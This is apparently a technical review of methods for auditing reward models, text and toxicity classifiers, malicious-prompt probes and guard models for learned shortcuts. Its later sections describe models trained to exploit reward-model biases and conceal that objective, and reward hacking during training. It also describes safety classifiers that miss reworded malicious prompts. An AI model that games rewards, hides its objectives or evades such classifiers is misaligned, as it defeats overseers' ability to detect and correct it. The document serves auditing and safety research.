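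In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six reward models based on Llama 3.1 rely on formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and a plain copy of each. For every autoencoder feature, they measured how much more active it was in the formatted version and how consistent the difference was. They then switched off the ten features with the best scores on these two measures. Most of the high-scoring features were in the second to fourth layers, where models tend to process the surface form of text.

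They tested the result on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting in the Easy split, both answers have the same formatting in the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has better formatting in the Hard split. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models and the accuracy of one of them, Tulu, in percent.

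| Split | Six models, before | Six models, own features off | Tulu, before | Tulu, own features off | Tulu, features found in Skywork off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1 | 83.0 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 54.2 |
| Normal | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 63.4 |
| Hard | 46.2 | 53.5 | 33.9 | 44.2 | 62.3 |

Accuracy rose where formatting had misled the models and fell where it had helped them, which is good evidence that they relied on these features. A model that ignored formatting would do equally well on the Easy and Hard splits, but the gap between them only shrank from 42 points to 30. The ten features therefore account for less than a third of the effect, although some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style, such as length.

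The last column gives the results when an auditor uses features from another model. Accuracy on the Hard split rose by 28 points, which Sun and colleagues present as successful transfer. But accuracy on the Normal split, where formatting cannot matter, fell by 10 points, so the intervention also removed something that Tulu's scoring of content relies on. In any internal test, a drop on matched pairs like these is a useful warning of the same problem.

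The method is limited by its autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 rather than on reward models. From the eleventh layer on, they could no longer reproduce the reward models' internal states. Even in the earlier layers, passing the state through the autoencoder without switching anything off changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14, which is about as large as some of the biases in the search by Wang and colleagues. The auditor should therefore compare the score after switching off a feature with the score after reconstruction alone, not with the original score. Features that appear only in later layers, where style and content mix, cannot be tested this way without an autoencoder trained on the reward model itself.

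Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler intervention, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text from the model's internal state. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simpler intervention subtracts the same amount from plain responses as from formatted ones. A better test would treat the average difference as a direction and remove only as much of it as each response contains.

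These tests start from a suspected feature, and finding unknown biases inside a reward model has proved harder. Wang and colleagues looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raise the score, but report that their first attempts were less fruitful than the search through text. An internal feature's correlation with the output is also a poor guide to its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify? (2026)* examined language models rather than reward models, and selected the features with the largest regression coefficients. These coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the change in output caused by altering the feature's value. Depending on the setting, between 21% and 50% of them had the wrong sign.

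*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that an auditor can trace each score to a small number of features, though this helps only with models built that way. *SAFER (2025)* works on an existing reward model. It picks out safety-related features and tests them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data.

Feature descriptions can mislead here too. Sun and colleagues identified a feature that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text, but GPT-4o mini described it as responding to sections that highlight key features of items or concepts. An auditor who trusted that description might have mistaken a formatting shortcut for a sensible preference for informative answers. A quick way to check is to remove the asterisks and leave every word in place. If the feature stops activating, it detects the asterisks.

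## Screening text and safety classifiers

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava automate the whole sequence for text classifiers, from proposing features to repairing the model. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. One run of discovery and editing cost under $10 in language model fees.

Their main task is natural language inference. The classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The training set, MNLI, suits this kind of test because researchers already know several of its shortcuts. Hypotheses that contradict the premise often contain a negation, and implied hypotheses tend to reuse the premise's words.

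### From unlabelled examples to ten rules

GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as an executable rule, such as one that checks whether the two sentences share more than two words. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates, and merging those with similar descriptions left 395. Qwen3-32B then checks whether each rule's output on real examples matches the rule's description, and GPT-4o rewrites the rules that fail. After this check and a second round of merging, 172 rules remained.

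Hiding the labels is only partial protection, because GPT-4o can usually infer them from the sentences. Its training data probably also included descriptions of MNLI's shortcuts, which researchers published years ago, and the prompt includes an explicit request for spurious patterns. Finding the known shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that the method would find unknown ones.

The program next splits the 5,000 examples, using 70% for discovery and 30% for validation, and builds a two-by-two table for every combination of rule and label. For negation in the hypothesis, the published statistics imply roughly this table in the validation examples:

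| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 158 | 140 |
| No negation | 342 | 860 |

The odds of a contradiction are 158/140 with a negation and 342/860 without one, so the odds ratio is about 2.8. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a table at least this uneven would be if the rule and the label were unrelated, given the row and column totals. It remains accurate for rules that apply to only a few examples. A rule passes discovery if it is significant at 0.05 after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, has an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and applies to at least five examples. It must then be significant on the validation examples, also with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

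A further filter drops rules that cover more than 90% of the examples with the label, which may be part of the label's definition. Another drops rules that predict the label correctly less than 35% of the time. This second filter removes very little on MNLI, which has three equally common labels, because guessing is right 33% of the time. The program ranks the remaining rules by the average of the rescaled logarithm of the odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that the rule covers, and the share of the rule's predictions that are correct. It keeps one rule from each group of rules that tend to apply to the same examples, and returns the top ten.

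This ranking can favour rules that apply to very few examples. The top-ranked rule matches examples with words like "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, and has an odds ratio of 10. But it covers only 1% of contradictions, so the odds ratio comes from about six validation examples, five of which are contradictions.

### Testing whether the classifier uses a rule

The first test of reliance uses unedited examples where the cue and the label disagree, such as neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. A classifier that relies on negation should predict contradiction more often for these pairs than for pairs without a negation. All ten rules passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa. However, pairs with negations may be harder for other reasons, so passing does not establish reliance.

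For the second test, GPT-4o edits examples so that the rule no longer applies but the relation between the sentences stays the same. A program confirms that the rule no longer applies, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The classifier is considered to use a rule if the edits lower its average probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

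BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six. Which rules each model used did not change across its three training runs. The table shows six of the ten rules, with the change in BERT's probability for each.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
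| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolute terms in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a feature. The conclusion is right, but this row is poor evidence for it. The rule's average effect was about as large as those of rules that passed. Relative to its spread, it was slightly larger than the effect of negation (0.32 against 0.28 standard deviations), which passed with 421 pairs. This rule had only 27 pairs, and they put the chance of detecting such an effect with that many at 34%, so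 BERT may well use the rule. The fourth row supports the conclusion better, because RoBERTa's average change on those 78 pairs was close to zero.

Imperfect edits could also create false positives. A person checked 50 accepted MNLI edits and found that five had slightly changed the meaning, for instance from "never" to "rarely". An accurate classifier should be less confident of a contradiction after such a change. If its probability fell by 50 points in a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by 5 points, exceeding the 3-point threshold without any shortcut. However, both models scored the same edited pairs, so these changes in meaning would probably have affected RoBERTa as well as BERT. They are therefore unlikely to explain the rules that only BERT used.

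A bigger problem is that when several of the ten rules apply to an example, GPT-4o tries to remove all the matching features in one edit, and each removed feature is credited with the whole change. In one published example, about temples in Nepal, a single edit removed features matching four contradiction rules. Some rules also overlap by definition, since any hypothesis with "no" or "none" also satisfies the general negation rule. The nine confirmed rules may therefore reflect as few as three shortcuts: shared words, length, and negation together with absolute terms. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is an upper limit on what each feature contributes alone.

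The rules still helped repair the models. On HANS, a test set in which shared words often mislead, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4%, barely above guessing, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews as a control, expecting the edit test to find nothing. The statistical tests selected ten rules in each of two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Nearly all the rules were lists of words like "excellent" or "terrible". Five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB applied to enough reviews for the edit test. BERT used none of the thirteen, and the edits changed its probabilities by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

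Their explanation is that sentiment words, unlike negation or shared words, are what the task measures. A sentiment classifier ought to respond to such words, so this would explain why reliance on them is acceptable, but not why the test found none. Redundancy is a more likely explanation. An edited review has to stay negative, and the average IMDB review has 231 tokens, so plenty of other negative wording remains after "terrible" is gone. BERT evidently does not depend on these particular word lists, but it may depend heavily on sentiment words in general.

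The toxicity results weaken the original explanation. Insults are just as much a part of what a toxicity label measures, yet the insult rule had the largest effect of any rule on that task.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Researchers often use CivilComments, a dataset with about 269,000 online comments in its training set, to test whether a toxicity classifier reacts to the mere mention of a group. Annotators labeled each comment for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white.

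*UNMASK* used none of the identity records. Six of its ten rules still contain identity terms, and together they cover every identity except male and female. The other four match words about racism and sexism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

In the edit test, both models used all ten rules. Removing the features behind the six identity rules lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points, and removing those behind the insult rule lowered it by 67. These edits again removed several features together, so if a comment insults a religious group, the identity rule and the insult rule are each credited with the effect of removing both features. A stricter version, which removed one feature and kept the others, confirmed every rule for BERT except the one for interjections. Even a confirmed rule may not be a shortcut. Most people would count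 insults as part of toxicity, for example.

Ravuru and Srivastava repaired the models by retraining the final layer on data that the rules had helped to balance. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and label, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study reached 70.1% with BERT using hand-labelled groups. The table compares the method with simpler ways of finding the features, using the same repair on BERT.

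| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
| Ten single words most associated with the label | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| Associated words that also pass the statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o's proposals without statistical tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

The ten single words in the second row are all insults, and none names an identity. They still raised worst-group accuracy by almost six points on average, so such a gain is weak evidence that a screen found the responsible feature. The advantage of the rules from *UNMASK* also depends on the repair method. With product of experts, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the suspected features, the insult words reached 69.3% and the rules only 66.0%. In that setting, classifiers repaired with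 the rules flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones than classifiers repaired with the simpler sources, for all eight identities.

Newer classifiers can have the opposite problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four current language models to identify hate speech in sentences built from 421 templates. Each template appears once for each of seven groups, changing only the group's name, so the comparison does not depend on a rewriter. All four had balanced accuracy above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models often treated the missed statements as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

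Wang and Song made 56 comparisons (seven groups, four models and two kinds of error) with uncorrected 95% intervals, so two or three would exclude zero by chance. A third model's gap of 1.6 points for women is therefore doubtful. Hy4's gap is more credible because it was still 6.7 points with the second prompt, and researchers reported the same weakness in older classifiers in 2021.

Comparing identical templates also showed that much of one apparent bias came from the test set. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Eight of the 13 false alarms for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes only for some groups. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses a simpler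 measure for 56 language models, comparing how often each model flags comments that mention different groups. A gap on that measure may reflect differences between the comments as well as bias in the classifier.

### Preference data without a reward model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and validation stages on the six parts of RewardBench 2. They didn't test any reward models, so the results describe only which responses the benchmark marks as correct.

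In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, responses over 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4), as were those with more than three bullet points (6.1). In the safety part, chosen responses were more likely to contain apologetic language (25.5) or, after a prompt about personal information, a refusal phrase (161). In mathematics, chosen responses were more likely to offer to solve the problem "step by step". None of the 95 candidates passed in the part on following precise instructions.

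Ravuru and Srivastava say these results recover known reward-model biases, which goes too far. Refusing to reveal personal information is often correct, and the length finding contradicts the known preference for long answers. The results are more useful as a warning about the benchmark, because a reward model that simply favoured apologies could do well on the safety part without judging whether a refusal was appropriate.

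### Probes for malicious prompts

Some safety classifiers use a language model's internal state instead of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones using the numbers inside the model after it has processed the prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, combining one dataset of malicious prompts with one of harmless prompts.

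Probes trained to detect malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but far less accurate on other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on prompts like its training data, but detected only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. The highest detection rate on either dataset was 43.4%. The probes still classified most harmless prompts from a new dataset as harmless, so their main error was missing malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources.

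Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases, to test how much of the original task could be solved from surface wording. It reached 84–100% accuracy, usually above 95%, so high accuracy on these datasets requires no understanding of harm. This does not prove that the probes also count words, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

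They then varied content and phrasing separately. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous parts of malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. It then paraphrased these harmless prompts. A third test used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Test prompts | Harmful content | Phrasing of malicious prompts | Result |
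|---|---|---|---|
| Original malicious prompts | yes | yes | 99–100% detected |
| Harmless replacements | no | yes | 63–92% false alarms |
| Harmless replacements, paraphrased | no | no | 0–17% false alarms |
| Harmless XSTest questions | no | not controlled | 40–80% false alarms |

The prompts in the first two rows have the same phrasing, but the content changes from harmful to harmless. A probe that detected harm would stop flagging the prompts, but these probes mostly continue to flag them. The third row keeps the harmless content and changes the phrasing, and most of the false alarms disappear. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that the probes rely on phrasing.

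The controls are imperfect. GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, which can produce odd sentences, and paraphrasing may have made these more natural as well as changing their form. The XSTest result is harder to interpret because many of its questions also have a "how to" form, so the false alarms could come from the alarming words, the phrasing or both.

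*The Illusion of Intent* tested the effect of wording more directly by removing lexical cues from the prompts. The probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had lost its only cue should fall to 0.5, the level of guessing. An AUC below 0.10 means the probes ranked the prompts almost in reverse, so the removal may have introduced a new cue that pointed to the wrong class.

The language models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the answers were correct 96.5–100% of the time on four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had learned an easier distinction that also separated their training data.

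### Guard models and their training data

Researchers have also found shortcuts in guard models, which are fine-tuned safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, mostly by testing for shortcuts they already suspected. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, report that guard models often rely too heavily on keywords that correlate with the labels in their training data, and lose accuracy when those keywords change.

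In *InjecGuard* (2024), two leading guards against prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads) flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". The paper's test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. For the Granite guard, the rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Each group has only about 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four prompts. Guards like Qwen3Guard are also designed mainly to detect harmful content, so a test built on the vocabulary of prompt injection may miss the keywords that affect them most.

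The way developers assemble training data can also create a shortcut. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels in two widely used datasets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of those refusals are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labelled "harmful". This is probably because developers often get harmless responses from models trained to refuse and harmful responses from models without such training. Feng and colleagues found that several guards, including some whose training data is not public, give too much weight to refusal language when classifying responses as harmful or unharmful.

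Part of an automated screen would fail because of this imbalance. The first reliance test in *UNMASK* needs examples where the cue and the label disagree, but WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals among its responses to harmful prompts. No choice of adjustment set would help either, because there would still be nothing to compare with the harmless refusals. An auditor would have to collect or write new examples. The screen's statistical tests would at least still flag the association.

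As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a complete automated screen on a current guard model, from proposing features through statistical tests to verified edits. The closest is *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which screens the features of a probe that detects malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained the probe repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 on datasets it had not seen. Training on many datasets therefore helped a great deal compared with the two-dataset probes above, but the probe still detected only 43% of HarmBench when HarmBench was left out.

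To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a second probe on features from a sparse autoencoder and took the 50 with the largest weights. For each feature, Fomin divided its weight with one dataset left out by its weight with all datasets included, and kept the lowest ratio across the datasets. If leaving out a dataset reduces a weight from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the ratio is 0.25. Fomin classed features with a ratio of 0.5 or less as shortcuts, which made up 28% of the 50 features for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share for Llama depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

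Six of the 14 features were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good detectors if judged by activity alone. The method doesn't require naming the features or using a hand-written list. However, a feature that detects a real type of attack will also lose weight if only one dataset contains that attack, and weight can shift between correlated features for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. When Fomin removed all 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the flagged features cause the loss of accuracy on new datasets.

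## Estimating what the screen missed

All 95 candidate rules in *UNMASK* failed on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that discovery alone cannot establish whether those responses contain no surface signal or a signal that their rules cannot express. An empty result may also mean that there are too few examples of the feature for a test to detect its effect, or that the feature does not vary in the texts at all. Wang and colleagues probably found the triple spaces only because one sampled response contained a typing error.

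### Power for rare features

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Suppose a feature appears in 0.5% of 5,000 responses, which is 25 cases, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The difference in average score between responses with and without the feature then has a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/4,975), or 0.20. Nearly all of this error comes from the 25 cases, so adding responses without the feature would hardly help. The observed difference has to reach 0.73 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 candidates.

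| True effect on the score | Power at 0.05, no correction | Power with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 12% |
| 1.0 | over 99% | 91% |

The screen would miss the smaller effect in almost nine audits out of ten. But under the idealised formula for RLHF with β = 0.1, training would increase the share of responses containing a feature with that effect from 0.5% to 43%. The auditor would need about 16,300 responses, including 82 with the feature, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

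These figures are for perfect measurement. If a language model labels the feature with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it correctly flags 20 of the 25 cases and wrongly flags about 249 other responses. A true effect of 1.0 is then measured as 0.07, and power with a Bonferroni correction falls from 91% to under 1%.

For every candidate that fails, the auditor should report the smallest effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting. With 25 perfectly measured cases, that effect is 0.90, so a negative result rules out very little.

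### Planting shortcuts

Power calculations only cover features on the list. To test the whole pipeline, including whether it proposes the right candidates, the auditor can plant shortcuts and estimate recall as the share the screen finds.

The simplest way to plant a shortcut is to add a bonus to the score whenever a response has the feature, as Wang and colleagues did to check their recall. The auditor can also change some of the preference labels and retrain the reward model. This requires a training run, but the network then learns the shortcut from data, as it would learn a natural one. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold text suggests that changing less than 1% of the pairs can be enough. The auditor then has to confirm with edited pairs that the model learned the shortcut, because otherwise a shortcut the model never learned would be counted as one the screen missed.

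The planted features should vary in form as well as in content. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark with 351 planted mechanisms in seven families. Some apply only to a subpopulation, some reverse direction depending on another variable, and some have effects that do not steadily rise or fall. In a reward model, these might be a bonus for lists only on how-to questions, a bonus for spacing on some topics that becomes a penalty on others, and a bonus for length that disappears after 300 words. The benchmark keeps the variables and distributions of real datasets but generates new observations partly from the planted mechanisms.

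Each feature's strength and prevalence should be close to the smallest that matter in practice. Almost any screen will find a bonus of 3.0 on a feature in 40% of responses, so effects of 0.5 and 1.0, each at a prevalence of 1% and 10%, would be more informative. Someone other than the people running the screen should choose the features and decide in advance what counts as finding one. *Searching for What Matters* notes that a proposal can include the right variables and still be wrong about the conditions, direction or size of the effect.

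Suppose the screen finds 7 of 10 planted shortcuts. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7, n = 10 and z = 1.96, this gives 0.64 ± 0.25, so recall could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. If the same screen has confirmed 14 natural shortcuts, a recall of 70% implies 20 in total, with an interval of about 16 to 35. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the recall interval to 60–78%. Even finding all 10 of 10 would be compatible with a recall of 72%.

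Recall also helps to interpret an empty result. Suppose three shortcuts exist and the screen misses each one independently. It will find none of them about 3% of the time if its recall is 70%, and about 22% of the time if its recall is 40%.

All of this assumes that natural shortcuts are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder to find. People tend to plant features that they can describe in a few words and detect with a simple program. The goblin habit at OpenAI was more complicated than a planted bonus for the word "goblin" would have been. Further investigation showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons belonged to the same family of verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

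### The hidden-objective auditing game

The best-known audit with a planted answer is the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. Its target was a language model that exploited reward-model biases, rather than a reward model. The organisers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for Python code with camelCase variable names. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them for a simulated reward. After this training, the model also exploited the other five more often, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. Further training taught it to hide this objective.

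Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace an odd behaviour (ending a poem with verses about the poem itself) to the reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Route | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | inspected features active on a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours | 1.5 |
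| 2 | same as team 1 | listed odd behaviours, then followed related autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, no autoencoders | pre-wrote the start of the model's replies to make it reveal keywords, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | queries through an API only | failed | over 70 |

All three successful teams found the artificial documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in their pretraining sample. Team 3 first found them by accident, through a fictional name that appeared in both the reinforcement learning data and a planted document, but it was already planning to search for "reward model". Listing all 52 biases was then easy, because the model would recite them when asked about the fictional study behind them. Marks and colleagues accept that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data. They later found that an ordinary search by meaning,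 using team 1's sentence as the query, ranked a planted document 20th, so the autoencoders were not essential.

No reward model comes with a document listing its shortcuts, so the successes of teams 1 to 3 are weak evidence about screening one. Team 4's result is more relevant, because the team had to work from the model's outputs. It identified less than 15% of the behaviours (at most seven of the 52). But even team 4 was questioning a language model that had learned to hide its objective, whereas a reward model returns a score for any text. The game tests auditors and their tools, and its results do not estimate the recall of a reward-model screen.

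In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B but did not run another blind game. In the original study, two techniques that query the model outside its role as an assistant revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. The same techniques revealed almost nothing from the new model once it had learned to conceal its objective. One feature of an existing sparse autoencoder was active when the model exploited several biases, such as quoting a country's population or recommending films. It also responds to chemistry terms and other technical content, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not know whether it would have led a team to the model's objective.

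### Success rates in a larger benchmark

One game with four teams cannot give a reliable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, producing 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

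With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which uses a second model to write varied openings of raw text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17.

The method of planting the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Recall on planted shortcuts may depend just as heavily on how the auditor plants them, so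 planting them in more than one way is worthwhile. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave traces that make all 56 models easier to audit than models whose problems arose naturally.

### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed shortcuts from natural findings alone. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They tag one catch, release it and count the tagged animals in the next. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that if every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second catch should roughly equal the tagged share of the whole population. Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to faults in code.

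For an audit, the two catches are the findings of two independent pipelines. Suppose one confirms 12 shortcuts and the other 10, with 6 in common. The first pipeline found 6 of the second's 10, so its recall is about 60%, and its 12 findings imply a total of 20:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the pipelines found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different shortcuts out of an estimated total of about 20, which leaves about four unseen. The standard error of the total is roughly 3, so this estimate is rough.

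The estimate is too low if the pipelines tend to find the same shortcuts. If both use the same language model to propose candidates, and this raises the overlap from 6 to 9, the estimated total drops to 13.3. The search then looks almost complete, because the pipelines have found 13 different shortcuts between them. A shared blind spot is worse because it can't be detected from the counts. Suppose 40 shortcuts exist and the language model can't propose 20 of them. The pipelines could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, and the estimate would be 20 instead of 40.

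Using a different language model in each pipeline only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another. Agreement was higher between related models and between more accurate ones, so replacing both models with better ones could increase the overlap.

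Software bugs show how large the problem can be. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 code repositories had fixed, and tested whether coding agents could find them in the earlier code. The best agent found 20.8%. Other models found 5% of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna missed in all nine runs, and 87% of those it found in all nine. If the other models had picked bugs at random within each type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. If a second agent found 15% of all bugs but 60% of the ones the first agent found, capture–recapture would put the total at a quarter of its real value.

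The pipelines should therefore differ in more than their language model. Within the same type of bug, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. A list written by people, or features from a sparse autoencoder, would probably make a better second sample than another language model's proposals. People and language models will both suggest length as a proxy, though, so their lists won't be fully independent.

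More elaborate models can account for some shortcuts being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models in which the chance of detection varies between bugs, or between both bugs and testers. Chao's 1984 estimator uses repeated runs and estimates the number of unseen items as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. If repeated runs find eight shortcuts once and four twice, the estimate is 64/8 = 8 unseen shortcuts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this method to samples from language models, and cautions that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same sampling process could eventually produce.

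There may be no definite number of unseen shortcuts. Paina and colleagues found that their agents' results fit a model with a stable core of frequent findings and an unlimited number of rare ones. An auditor should at least set a minimum effect size before counting.

It may be more useful to estimate how often the unseen shortcuts matter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates how likely a user is to meet an unrecorded defect by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of encounters. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true value 0.277. It errs on the cautious side, unlike Chao's estimate. If an auditor finds the main shortcut in each of 200 high-scoring responses, and six shortcuts appear only once, then roughly 3% of such responses probably depend on a shortcut not yet on the list.

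### Sampling optimised responses

None of these estimates covers a feature that is missing from the texts. One way to find more features is to select texts by their reward score. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that a larger n can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. An auditor can use this effect to look for those errors.

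If scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the feature that appears in 0.5% of responses and adds 1.0 to the score will appear in about 3.5% of the responses selected with n = 64. A sample of 5,000 selected responses then contains about 170 cases instead of 25, but the auditor has to generate and score 320,000 responses to get them. Because responses were selected by score, comparing scores within the sample would distort the estimated effects. The auditor should instead compare how common each feature is among selected and randomly chosen responses to the same prompts, then test the candidates by editing.

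Training a language model against the score can amplify a feature much further. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using one reward model for clinical counselling and another for creative writing. Over 200 training steps, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In both tasks, the score kept rising while results on an outside benchmark eventually fell.

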